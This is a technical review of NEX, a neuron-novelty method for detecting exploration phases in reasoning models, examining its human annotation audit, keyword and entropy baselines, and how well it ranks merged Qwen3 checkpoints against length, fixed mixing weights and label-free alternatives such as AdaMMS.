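The paper doesn't report how often the two annotators agreed with each other or how they resolved disagreements. If each matched the algorithm on 89.6% of blocks, they could have agreed with each other on anywhere from 79.3% to 100% of blocks. The rule for combining their labels could also change the result substantially. If a block counted as correct whenever at least one annotator agreed with the algorithm, two annotators who each independently agreed with it on about 68% of blocks would also produce the 89.6% figure.

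It is also unclear whether the annotators knew the algorithm's labels. Even if the labels were hidden, an annotator who read the blocks in order could recognise one and guess the algorithm's label for the next without reading it, because the phases alternate.

The algorithm also set where each block begins and ends. An annotator who thought exploration stopped halfway through a block could give it only one label. The audit therefore tests whether the algorithm labels its blocks correctly, but not whether it finds the right boundaries. Counting blocks also gives a phase of two rows the same weight as one of 50, so agreement weighted by the amount of text could be higher or lower.

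All the blocks come from one model, which reasons at length. NEX compares merged checkpoints that range from this model to one that answers directly, and by default finds the phases separately for each checkpoint. The audit provides no evidence that the phases match the text equally well across that range.

### Marker words

The annotation guidelines list the words "wait", "but" and "maybe" as signs of exploration, along with correcting errors, reinterpreting the problem, considering cases and forming hypotheses. Signs of exploitation include long calculations, substitution and drawing conclusions from an earlier result. An annotator could follow much of this guidance just by looking for those words, so the algorithm's agreement with the annotators needs to be compared with that of a simple keyword rule.

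Such rules already exist. *SEAL* (2025) classifies a reasoning step as reflection if it starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "hold on" or "let me check", and as a transition if it starts with "Alternatively" or mentions another approach. It counts everything else as execution. Treating the first two groups as E-phase and execution as X-phase would give a ready-made control for NEX. *ReflCtrl* (2025) uses a similar rule and checks it with a language model. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searches DeepSeek-R1's output for a list of reflection words, and "wait" accounts for about 97.2% of the matches.

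The rule would need to count how often marker words occur, because a long block will usually contain at least one. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, measured 3.93 occurrences of "wait" per 1,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. If that rate applied here, about three quarters of 350-token blocks would contain the word even if it were scattered at random.

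NEX can't be detecting only marker words such as "wait". It counts a neuron as new only the first time the neuron becomes active in a response, so repeating "wait" doesn't keep raising the novelty slope. A change of approach after the word could raise the slope, and that would be evidence for the method. Hiding the marker words from annotators would show whether they can still recognise these changes.

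A second control would apply the same hidden Markov model to token entropy and compare the resulting phases with the same human labels. This would directly test Chen, Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the novelty slope is better than entropy at finding exploration. They report that the two measures correlate at only 0.43, and that in 34.7% of rows one is high and the other low. They base their conclusion on inspecting such rows, but give only examples.

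One of the paper's examples conflicts with the annotation guidelines. In it, the model continues a chain of additions with almost no uncertainty. The paper calls this exploration because it recruits a few new neurons, and counts entropy as wrong for indicating exploitation. But the guidelines classify extensive numerical computation as exploitation, so an annotator who followed them would also label it exploitation.

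### What other annotation studies measure

"Exploration" covers several activities that other studies label separately. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) assign each sentence to one of eight categories: reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring, verifying, monitoring and answering. They adapted the categories from Alan Schoenfeld's theory of how people solve mathematical problems. The theory grew out of hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud (*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, 2025).

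In the NEX paper's sample E-phase, the model writes "Wait, but let's check with the n=3 case to be sure" and confirms a formula for two small numbers. Under the eight-category scheme, this would most naturally count as verifying. A single E-phase label could hide the difference between exploring and verifying, which may relate to correctness in opposite ways. Li, Fan and colleagues used the category shares and the transitions between categories to predict correctness for 500 responses from five reasoning models. A higher share of exploring predicted a wrong answer (with a coefficient of −0.54), and a higher share of verifying predicted a correct one (0.21). Moving from exploring to monitoring also predicted a correct answer, while moving straight from exploring to an answer predicted a wrong one. The comparison mixes questions, so some of the effect may come from hard questions requiring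 more exploration.

Li, Fan and colleagues used GPT-5 to label 410,991 sentences, after comparing it and three other models with human labels for 7,067 sentences. GPT-5 agreed with 86.3% of the human labels, less than the 89.6% in the NEX audit. Its kappa of about 0.83 was higher than the audit's, because chance agreement is only about 20% with these eight categories. The main text doesn't report how well the human annotators agreed with one another, so it's hard to know how close GPT-5 comes to the best result one could expect.

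Definitions of reflection also vary. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step as reflection only if it explicitly monitors, evaluates or revises the model's own reasoning. Considering a new case of the problem would be exploration under the NEX guidelines but not reflection under this definition. High agreement shows that annotators and an algorithm apply one set of categories consistently, but other categories might describe the reasoning better.

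Kou and colleagues show why good overall agreement with human labels may not be enough for comparing models. Ten people with PhD-level training labelled 60 sentences without seeing suggested answers. The sentences came from the base version of OLMo-3, an open model, and a later checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning. By the panel's labels, the estimated share of sentences that revised earlier reasoning rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% in the later checkpoint. A language model judging the same sentences had a kappa of 0.64 with the panel, but by its labels the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because most of its errors were base-model sentences wrongly labelled as revisions. A second language model had a kappa of 0.71 and correctly found an increase.

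The sample is small, so the true share for the later checkpoint could plausibly be from about 4% to 36%. But the same thing could happen with NEX if its phase detection made more errors on some merges than on others. A kappa of 0.79 on the Thinking endpoint can't rule this out.

Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't report agreement between annotators, because their panel settled on labels by discussion instead of having two people label independently. They also replaced an earlier audit in which an AI had drafted the labels for the panel to confirm. Replacing it was a useful precaution because people tend to accept a reasonable suggestion.

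Their results also show that kappa can be low when one label is rare. In one of their audits, the first judge had a kappa of only 0.19 but scored 0.79 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that is less sensitive to rare labels. The NEX audit doesn't have this problem because both labels are common. Its AC1 is about 0.79 under either reading of the table, the same as its kappa.

### Written reflection and the model's computation

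Even perfect labels would describe only the text, and passages that look alike can have very different effects on the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each reasoning step by having the model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then comparing how often the continuations reached the original response's final answer.

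In one geometry response, the probability didn't change when the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, but it rose from about 52% to about 94% when the model later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both steps would count as exploration under the NEX guidelines. When Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the important steps from the text, the more capable ones did better than chance but fell well short of what the noise in the measurements would allow. Training a model for the task helped a lot on incorrect responses, but much less on correct ones. This suggests that the text often lacks the information needed to tell useful exploration from useless exploration, though it doesn't establish a limit for human readers.

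There is also evidence that written reflection corresponds to changes inside the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its hidden states during reasoning. On easy multiple-choice questions, the classifiers could often identify the answer long before the text revealed it, so the model kept writing after its answer was largely settled. On harder science questions, the answer emerged in the hidden states and the text at closer to the same time. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the classifiers' predicted answer also changed substantially. However, results were inconsistent on whether the written turning point and the internal change happened at the same step. Reflective text may therefore be better at identifying responses in which the model changed its mind than at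 identifying when the change happened. NEX depends on that timing because it compares each E-phase with the X-phase immediately after it.

Exploration can also occur without reflective text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by repeatedly updating its hidden state instead of writing out its steps. The model first spread probability over several answers, then settled on one, and in 32% of cases later switched to another. Qwen3 has a different design, so this result doesn't show that it does the same.

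The word "wait" is an even less reliable sign of exploration when comparing models. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the models still hardly ever wrote "wait". In models that do use the word, it can indicate an error. When the researchers added an arithmetic error to a partial solution, the final reinforcement-learning checkpoint of OLMo-3 wrote "wait" within two sentences 73.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% without the error. For the base model, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%. "Wait" is therefore stronger evidence of an error in the final checkpoint than in the base model, and annotators who use the same word list for both would miss this difference.

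### Useful exploration and what neurons represent

The case for NEX rests on three claims: its phases match the reasoning in the text, its neuron weights identify useful exploration, and its scores predict correctness. The audit tests only the first claim. The annotators labelled phases but didn't judge whether exploration was useful or evaluate the neuron weights or scores. Even if NEX identified every phase correctly, it could still assign weights badly, because the weights depend on neuron reuse. Its scores could also predict correctness for reasons unrelated to exploration, such as response length.

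Labels for useful reflection would need different criteria. *THINK-Bench* (2025) counts a reflection as correct only if its conclusion matches a reference answer and it uses a new insight to find an error or confirm an earlier result. Repetition, wrong conclusions and proposals that the model never carries out don't count. Annotators could apply these criteria to NEX cycles and check whether the cycles that meet them have higher reuse shares.

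Calling a neuron "effective" because it has a positive weight is also an explanation of what the neuron does, and explanations of neurons are easy to confirm if people look only at favourable examples. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that activates for dogs and cats. If people see only images that activate the neuron and judge whether each fits the explanation, "pets" and "animals" both get a perfect score. They can tell that "animals" is wrong only if they also see an animal that doesn't activate the neuron, such as a bear or a monkey.

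Oikarinen and colleagues propose two sanity checks for measures of explanation quality. One removes half of the correct labels at random, and the other adds labels that don't belong, which makes the concept too broad. A good measure should give a lower score after either change. Of the 18 measures they tested, five passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, F1-score and intersection over union (the Jaccard index). Passing is necessary but doesn't prove that a measure is reliable.

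The second check can be applied to the NEX audit by treating the algorithm's phase label as the neuron and "exploration" as the explanation. If the groups in the table are the algorithm's labels, changing a random half of the annotators' exploitation labels to exploration makes the annotations much worse but raises agreement in the E-phase group from 98.2% to 99.1%, because a broader definition of exploration fits more of these blocks. Kappa passes the check, dropping from 0.79 to 0.40. The 98.2% figure shows little on its own, since broad guidelines could produce it.

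A comparable test of the neuron weights would start with people judging which passages contain useful exploration. It would then measure how active the positively weighted neurons are in all passages, including calculations and failed attempts. If they were equally active everywhere, "effective" would be the wrong description for them, even if transplanting them raised accuracy.

### The missing preference test

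Chen, Feng and colleagues also say, in the introduction to their data-selection experiments, that annotations show people prefer the reasoning in correct responses with higher NEX scores. But neither the results section nor the appendix reports any preference judgements, the number of annotators or comparisons, or how often annotators preferred the response that NEX selected.

The appendix gives no averages, only two cases in which the selected responses are shorter and contain fewer "wait" markers. It also describes their structure as clearer, meaning that they reach the key derivations faster and with less preamble, but does not measure this. Shorter reasoning may well be easier to read, but a response can also be short because it skips a necessary step. The test would need people to judge which response reasons better.

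An annotation study would also need to control for length. Annotators could compare two correct responses to the same question that differ in length by less than 10%, shown in random order with their scores hidden. If people really preferred the higher-scoring response 60% of the time, about 200 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% significance level.

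### A stronger annotation study

A new study of the phases should include both endpoint models and at least three merges between them, all answering the same problems. Researchers could choose 160 positions at random from each model's responses, without using the phases, and ask people to label the 32 tokens at each position after reading the text before them. This would keep the algorithm from influencing what people label and reveal errors near its boundaries. With balanced labels and about 90% agreement, 160 independent positions would estimate kappa to within about 0.1 for each model. Positions from the same response aren't independent and provide less information, so researchers should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole problems, as Kou and colleagues do.

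Three people should label every position independently and in random order, without knowing the model, the algorithm's label, the NEX score or whether the answer is correct. Exploring, verifying and calculating should be separate categories, which the researchers can combine later. For half of the positions, the researchers should replace marker words such as "wait" with a neutral symbol. They should report how well the annotators agreed before any discussion, and kappa for NEX, a keyword rule and an entropy-based segmentation. If NEX had a similar kappa for every model and beat the other two methods when the markers were hidden, that would be good evidence that its phases capture something beyond wording and uncertainty.

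The resampling method that Du and colleagues use is a better way to measure whether exploration is useful. Researchers could take 300 E-phases, generate 50 continuations from the start and 50 from the end of each, and compare the shares that reach the correct answer. This requires 30,000 continuations. The difference for a single phase would be unreliable, with a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, but 300 differences could show whether exploration with a higher reuse share tends to help more. Comparing phases at similar positions in the response would keep the advantage of early exploration from confounding the comparison.

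The final test would check whether the score depends on where the phases begin and end. Researchers could shift the phase boundaries by a random amount within each response, recompute the neuron weights and rank responses to the same questions again. If NEX selected correct responses as often with the shifted boundaries as with the original ones, its performance would not depend on how well the phases agree with human labels.

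## How well NEX predicts the accuracy of merged checkpoints

NEX is useful for choosing a merge if its scores rank checkpoints by accuracy, whatever its phases mean. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked, but did not answer, whether it is possible to predict the best mixing weight for a task without a compute-heavy search. NEX is one proposed way to do this. In a test by Chen, Feng and colleagues, it chose better checkpoints than response length or log-probability did. But the test involves only four rankings, and other researchers' results suggest that simply taking the Thinking endpoint may work about as well.

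### One ranking per family

Chen, Feng and colleagues built four families of checkpoints, one from the text-only Qwen3-4B models and three from the Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, which also handle images. Each family has about 20 checkpoints between an Instruct and a Thinking endpoint. The researchers computed every checkpoint's NEX score from the same 100 unlabelled problems, then measured its accuracy on five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025, BRUMO 2025 and GPQA.

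NEX scores each checkpoint once, using the same 100 problems, so it recommends the same checkpoint within a family for all five benchmarks. If one merge is best at mathematics and another at science, some regret is unavoidable. The 20 results, from four families on five benchmarks, therefore reflect only four choices.

### Exploration phases and accuracy

The argument for NEX starts from a simpler measure, the average number of E-phases in a checkpoint's responses. Across 19 Qwen3-4B checkpoints, accuracy rises with this number, peaks at about 11.6 phases and then falls. An inverted-U curve fitted to these checkpoints explains 90% of the variance in accuracy. The other model families follow this pattern less closely, with accuracy rising, levelling off and sometimes declining. Chen, Feng and colleagues conclude that a model can explore too little or too much.

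The phase count alone can't rank checkpoints, because one with 9 phases and one with 14 may be equally accurate, and someone without labels doesn't know the count at which accuracy peaks. Neuron weighting is meant to make the score rise steadily with accuracy. Neurons from redundant cycles get negative weights, so wasted exploration should lower the score.

The paper gives two values for the resulting correlation in the Qwen3-4B family, 0.864 in the text and 0.886 in the caption of the plot. Their squares give 75% and 78% of the variance explained, less than the 90% for the fitted curve. So the weighting doesn't make the prediction more precise, but it produces a rising line, which can be used to rank checkpoints without the labels needed to locate the curve's peak.

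It's less clear why the weighting should have this effect. NEX counts a cycle as productive if its reuse share is above the median for the same response, so at most half of the cycles count as productive, whether the response has 6 or 16. If a model adds several useless cycles, the median drops and some mediocre cycles then count as productive, so more wasted exploration doesn't automatically lower the score.

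Half of the 2,858 blocks in the human audit are E-phases, or about 14.3 for each of the Thinking endpoint's responses if it wrote one per problem. This places the Thinking endpoint in the fall after the peak, and the claim that models explore too much depends on this endpoint and the merges closest to it.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, tested merges of the same two Qwen3-4B models and found that accuracy barely fell from the best merge to the Thinking endpoint. With 64 responses per problem on AIME 2025, the best merge scored 80.5% and the endpoint 80.4%. The endpoint generated 30% more tokens, so some of its reasoning may well have been unnecessary, but it didn't noticeably lower accuracy.

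A limit on response length could explain the difference. Qwen, the team that develops these models, allowed 81,920 output tokens when it tested the Thinking model on reasoning tasks. Chen, Feng and colleagues allowed 32,768 in their training-data experiment. Wu and colleagues found that the Thinking endpoint's responses average 22,813 tokens on AIME 2025, so if the 32,768-token limit also applied in the ranking test, some responses would have been cut off before the answer. Accuracy would then fall for the checkpoints with the longest responses, even if their extra exploration was harmless. Rerunning those checkpoints with a higher limit would show whether the limit caused the difference.

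### Results by family

The table gives averages over the five benchmarks. Hit@3 counts the benchmarks on which the most accurate checkpoint was among the three with the highest scores.

| Family | Correlation with accuracy | Regret@1 (points) | Hit@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.859 | 0.90 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.782 | 5.70 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.869 | 2.04 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.601 | 2.05 | 0 of 5 |
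| All | 0.778 | 2.67 | 7 of 20 |

The correlation is a weak indicator of how good the choice will be. Qwen3-VL-4B has a higher correlation than Qwen3-VL-32B, yet its regret is almost three times as large and accounts for more than half of the total regret. Qwen3-4B has the lowest regret but only one hit. That can happen when several checkpoints near the top are almost equally accurate, because missing the best three then loses very little accuracy.

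Some of the regret is probably noise, because the checkpoint that scores highest on a 30-problem competition does so partly by luck. If five checkpoints are equally good and each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the five will be about 3.5 points above their true accuracy on average. Any selector would then appear to have an average regret of about 3.5 points.

With 20 candidates, a random ranking puts the best one in the top three 15% of the time, so the expected number of hits in 20 results is 3. If the results were independent, 7 or more hits would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the five benchmarks in each family share one ranking, so their results may not be independent. If the benchmarks agreed completely on the best checkpoint, each family would contribute five hits or none, and the probability of at least 7 hits by chance would be about 11%.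 The real probability is likely to be between the two. Seven hits are encouraging, but four of them come from one family.

### Why length does well on correlation and badly on regret

The paper compares NEX with three scores based on the output. The High-Entropy Sum (HES) adds up token entropies, so it tends to rise with the length of the output.

| Score | Correlation with accuracy | Regret@1 (points) | Hit@3 |
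|---|---|---|---|
| NEX | 0.778 | 2.67 | 35% |
| High-Entropy Sum | 0.748 | 6.22 | 10% |
| Length | 0.743 | 6.22 | 10% |
| Mean log-probability | 0.074 | 8.96 | 0% |

Both regrets are measured from the same best checkpoint, so the checkpoints selected using NEX were on average 3.55 points more accurate than those selected using length. That would be a worthwhile gain, but the difference in correlation is only 0.035.

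Most of the correlation comes from separating weak checkpoints from strong ones, which length does well. For Qwen3-4B on GPQA-Diamond, Wu and colleagues report 41.3% accuracy with 570 tokens per response at the Instruct endpoint, and 65.8% with 9,114 tokens at the Thinking endpoint. Near the Thinking endpoint, however, length usually keeps growing after accuracy has levelled off, so ranking by length tends to put that endpoint first even when a merge is better. HES and length have identical regret and Hit@3, which suggests that both ranked the same checkpoint first in every family. If that was the Thinking endpoint, NEX gained its advantage by ranking a merge first instead.

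Response length can also correlate weakly with accuracy and still identify a good checkpoint. In the same independent results, the correlation is only 0.49 over seven Qwen3-4B checkpoints on AIME 2025, because the Instruct endpoint produces longer responses than the midpoint (15,097 tokens against 11,189) but is less accurate. The checkpoint with the longest responses is only 0.1 points below the best.

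NEX and response length correlate with accuracy at 0.778 and 0.743 across the same checkpoints, so they must correlate with each other at 0.16 or more. NEX therefore tends to favour checkpoints that write longer responses, although among correct responses to one question it selected shorter ones. The paper doesn't explain this reversal.

Log-probability is clearly a poor guide here. Its average correlation near zero may still hide strong positive and negative correlations in different families.

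### Credited neurons and number of problems

In an ablation, Chen, Feng and colleagues credited every neuron active in a cycle instead of only the new ones from its E-phase. The correlation fell from 0.778 to 0.673 and regret rose from 2.67 to 3.83 points. This supports using new neurons, but not the authors' stronger conclusion that only these neurons distinguish productive from redundant exploration, since the altered score still predicts accuracy reasonably well. The altered score has a lower correlation than length, but also lower regret.

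The paper also tests NEX with 10 to 100 unlabelled problems, repeating each size with ten random seeds. The correlation soon stopped improving, and the paper concludes that 40 to 60 problems are enough. But regret declined steadily up to 100. Regret is the relevant measure for choosing a single checkpoint, so it makes sense to use all 100 problems, and more might help.

### Checkpoints along one path

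Twenty merges of the same two models provide much less evidence than 20 separately trained models. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* found that the internal representations of the merges form a continuous path from the Instruct to the Thinking model. The endpoints are also close, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer.

Using both linear and spherical interpolation adds little variety, because the two give nearly the same result when the endpoints are this close. Lan and colleagues report that the distance between the two Qwen3-4B endpoints is 7.9% of the length of the Instruct model's weight vector. If the two vectors are about equally long, the angle between them is about 4.5 degrees, and the linear midpoint is about 0.1% shorter than the spherical one.

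Accuracy also rises slowly along the path at first and then jumps. Lan and colleagues tested checkpoints in steps of 0.01 between λ = 0.6 and 0.7, where λ is the weight of the Thinking model, and found that the jump comes later on harder tests. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, it occurs between 0.60 and 0.63 on AIME 2024 and between 0.61 and 0.65 on AIME 2025, but starts only around 0.69 on HMMT 2025. A score that only separates checkpoints before the jump from those after it will correlate strongly with accuracy, but it won't help anyone choose among the good ones.

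The obvious baseline is λ itself. It costs nothing, because whoever makes the merge already knows it. Calculated from the accuracies that Wu and colleagues report, the correlations are:

| Models | Checkpoints | λ and accuracy, AIME 2025 | λ and accuracy, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

For Qwen3-4B, both values are higher than NEX's average of 0.859. The checkpoints and benchmarks differ, so this doesn't prove that λ would beat NEX in the same test. But it means that a correlation of 0.78 along such a path isn't good evidence that neuron activations contain useful information. For that, NEX would need to predict the differences that remain after accounting for λ.

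### Always taking the same point on the path

Regret is the better measure for NEX, but it also needs to be compared with the regret of simple policies. The NEX results omit the average regret of choosing at random and of using a fixed mixing weight. The independent results let us calculate both for two pairs of models. Each regret below is how many points a choice falls below the best checkpoint that Wu and colleagues tested. IFEval, which the NEX test doesn't include, measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

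| Models and benchmark | Random | Instruct | Midpoint | λ = 0.8 | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 16.4 | 33.9 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 7.0 | 24.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, IFEval | 6.7 | 3.4 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 24.0 | 12.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPQA-Diamond | 3.3 | 14.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, IFEval | 4.2 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

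The midpoint is a bad default. On AIME 2025 it does worse than a random choice for both pairs of models, because most of the jump in accuracy comes after it. The Thinking endpoint does well everywhere, with regret averaging 0.7 points over the four mathematics and science results, compared with NEX's 0.90 in the Qwen3-4B family and 2.67 overall. *OckBench* found the same order on its harder problems, where the Thinking model scored 22.0%, a merge 20.0% and the Instruct model 13.5%.

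A fixed weight of 0.8 does equally well and saves tokens, using 23% fewer than the Thinking endpoint with Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. Its low regret partly reflects hindsight, since these same results are a reason to recommend 0.8. Lan and colleagues independently found that the 0.8 merge of Qwen3-4B was more accurate than the Thinking model and gave shorter responses, although the best weight in their experiments was lower for the 30-billion-parameter pair. *GRIP* (2026), which learns separate mixing weights for different modules of the network, already uses 0.8 as the default Thinking weight in all its interpolation baselines.

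These figures aren't directly comparable with the NEX results. A family with 20 candidates is more likely than a family with 7 or 11 to contain one that scores well by chance, which raises every selector's regret. Three of the four NEX families are also vision-language models, which the independent results don't cover, and the Thinking endpoint may be a poor choice for them. If length did select the Thinking endpoint in each NEX family, that endpoint had an average regret of 6.22 points, far more than in the table above. The loss could have come from the models or from a limit on response length, and we would need to know which before crediting NEX with avoiding that endpoint. Publishing the regret of both endpoints and of λ = 0.8, using accuracies already measured, could answer most of this.

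### Scores that use different weights

By default, NEX learns neuron weights for each checkpoint from that checkpoint's own responses, which the paper calls self-calibration. NEX therefore scores two checkpoints with different weights, so a difference in their scores does not necessarily mean that the models used their neurons differently.

Suppose two checkpoints both have a total activation of 60 on neuron A and 40 on neuron B. Neuron A has a weight of 0.6 in both. Neuron B has a weight of −0.6 in the first checkpoint and −0.2 in the second. The first checkpoint's score is 36/(36 + 24) = 0.60, and the second's is 36/(36 + 8) = 0.82. The activations are the same in both checkpoints, so the whole difference in score comes from the weights.

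This is a problem because each set of weights reflects comparisons within a checkpoint's own responses, not the checkpoint's overall level of reuse, so the weights aren't on a common scale.

The high correlations don't remove this concern. Neighbouring merges are almost the same model, so their weights probably change gradually along the path. If the scale of the scores rose gradually from the Instruct to the Thinking endpoint for any reason, they would correlate with accuracy even if they didn't measure useful exploration.

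Using the same neuron weights for every checkpoint, such as those from the Thinking endpoint, would put the scores on a common scale. This assumes that a neuron has the same function in each merge, which is plausible for models this similar. The implementation notes mention an ablation with shared weights from a baseline model, but the ranking results don't include its correlation or regret. If shared weights produced much the same ranking, the concern about using separate weights would largely disappear.

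NEX also learns the neuron weights for each checkpoint from the same 100 problems it uses to score that checkpoint. A neuron that first appears in a single response can get a weight near 1 or −1 from that response and then affect the response's own score. Learning the weights on 50 problems and scoring the other 50 would show how much this matters, without requiring new responses.

### Testing beyond the Qwen3 path

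As of October 2026, no other research group seems to have published a replication of the ranking test, and every model family in it comes from Qwen3. Wu and colleagues also merged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Llama model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The accuracy of these merges follows a similar pattern, rising mostly between λ = 0.4 and 0.8. They would be a natural family to test next, but as long as accuracy mostly rises with λ, ranking them correctly would leave the same doubt.

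A harder test would use merges whose accuracy doesn't follow λ or length. The same researchers have already made some by merging only certain layers of the Qwen3-4B models at λ = 0.8 and leaving the other layers as in the Instruct model. The table gives the results on AIME 2025.

| Layers merged (of 36) | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.5 | 17,574 |
| Last 24 | 69.5 | 13,159 |
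| First 24 | 59.1 | 18,044 |
| Middle 12 | 54.7 | 20,679 |
| Last 12 | 51.4 | 14,987 |
| First 12 | 42.5 | 32,151 |

Among these six merges, response length has a correlation of −0.63 with accuracy. The least accurate merge gives the longest responses, so choosing by length would have a regret of 38 points. λ can't separate these merges. The number of merged layers helps separate them, but the three merges with 12 layers still differ in accuracy by up to 12 points. Ranking these six checkpoints correctly would be much better evidence for NEX than another high correlation along a simple path.

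NEX records only feed-forward neurons, so it may miss changes in accuracy that come from the attention parts of a model. Merges that treat the attention and feed-forward parts differently would test this. When Wu and colleagues left the attention parts out of the 0.8 merge, accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped from 80.5% to 71.5%, although 99.9% of responses still contained explicit reasoning. Both checkpoints have the same feed-forward weights, but attention affects the inputs to the feed-forward neurons, so their activations could still reveal the loss. NEX would have to detect a 9-point difference in accuracy between two models that both reason at length.

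## Other ways to choose a merge without labels

NEX ranks checkpoints that already exist. Other methods act earlier, choosing the mixing coefficient, the models to merge or the merge operator (the rule for combining weights, such as linear interpolation or SLERP). Two of them learn from the benchmark results of previous merges, so they need labels.

The earlier label-free approach, AdaMerging (2023), looks for the coefficients that minimise the merged model's output entropy on unlabelled inputs. *CrossMean* (Eliasof, 2026) describes it as tuning a coefficient for each layer on the test inputs themselves. *M-Loss* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes many rounds of merging.

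A model with low entropy can still be wrong. A merged image classifier that gave every picture the same label with complete certainty would have an entropy of zero, the best possible value. In the NEX experiments, mean log-probability, a related measure of confidence, hardly correlated with accuracy.

### AdaMMS: the coefficient where responses change least

*AdaMMS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses stability instead of confidence. It merges models that answer questions about images, and picks the merging coefficient at which a small change alters the fewest responses.

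Their models have different architectures, so they first match each weight in the base model with its counterpart in the other model. Weights without a counterpart stay as they are. Linear interpolation combines the rest, with α as the share of the other model. They then generate responses to the same 100 unlabelled inputs at α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. If $G_i(x)$ is the response to input x at the i-th coefficient, the score is

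$$D_i = \#\{x : G_i(x)\neq G_{i-1}(x)\} + \#\{x : G_i(x)\neq G_{i+1}(x)\}$$

and the coefficient with the lowest $D_i$ wins. Here is an invented example with 100 inputs:

| Coefficient α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that differ from the previous coefficient | – | 14 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 25 | 40 |
| $D_i$ | – | 23 | 15 | 18 | 37 | 65 | – |

At α = 0.2, nine responses differ from those at 0.1 and six from those at 0.3. The total of 15 is the lowest, so the method chooses 0.2.

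AdaMMS can't select the first or last coefficient because each has only one neighbour. The first coefficient gives the unmerged base model, so AdaMMS can never select the base model, even when merging makes it worse.

Two responses count as equal only if their text matches exactly. This works for short answers, but long pieces of reasoning almost never match. For reasoning models, one would have to compare final answers instead.

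### Results against labelled search

The fairest comparison with labelled search uses the same operator and coefficients, and measures how far the chosen merge scores below the best one. The averages below are calculated from the scores Du and colleagues report for merging LLaVA-OneVision-7B into Qwen2-VL-7B, on eight benchmarks scaled from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Average distance below the best merge (points) |
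|---|---|
| AdaMMS | 0.19 |
| Always α = 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Always α = 0.2 | 0.56 |
| No merge (Qwen2-VL) | 0.75 |
| Random choice from 0.1 to 0.5 | 3.16 |

AdaMMS found the best merge on four of the eight benchmarks, and its largest shortfall from the best merge was 1.2 points, on OKVQA, a test that combines images with general knowledge. But most of its gain over random choice comes from avoiding large coefficients, which always choosing 0.1 would also do. AdaMMS chose 0.1 on six benchmarks, so its advantage over always choosing 0.1 comes entirely from the other two. However, someone without labels wouldn't have known in advance that 0.1 was a good default.

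Merging also helps less than the paper suggests. The average gain over Qwen2-VL is 0.56 points. The paper's text gives 3.36, but that is the gain over the average of the two original models. Getting the 0.56 points requires choosing a merge separately for each benchmark, which means using three different merged models. The unmerged Qwen2-VL beat every merge on OCRBench and TextVQA, which test reading text in images.

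Du and colleagues compare AdaMMS with a labelled search only for a different operator. TIES drops the smallest weight changes from each model and resolves conflicts where the models changed a weight in opposite directions. For the merge of LLaVA-v1.5-7B into CogVLM-7B, the averages over eight benchmarks were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| TIES, default settings | 45.2 |
| TIES, settings chosen with 100 labelled examples | 55.7 |
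| TIES, settings chosen with all labelled test data | 57.1 |
| AdaMMS | 57.4 |

AdaMMS scored slightly higher on average than TIES with full labels, even though the settings for TIES were chosen on the test data. The higher average is mainly due to one benchmark, MME, where AdaMMS led by 5.1 points. TIES with full labels was ahead on five of the eight benchmarks. The result doesn't show that counting changed responses is better than using labels, because linear interpolation may suit these two models better than TIES does.

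A good coefficient can't make up for a poor choice of base model. When Du and colleagues used AdaMMS to merge CogVLM into a weaker model, mPLUG-Owl2, the merged model averaged 50.1 points, while CogVLM alone averaged 55.8.

### Stable but wrong

If two neighbouring merges give different responses to 3 of 100 questions, their accuracies can differ by at most 3 points. A low $D_i$ therefore means accuracy is nearly level around that coefficient. Du and colleagues assume that the accuracy curve has a single peak and gets steeper away from it on both sides, so it would be nearly level only near the peak.

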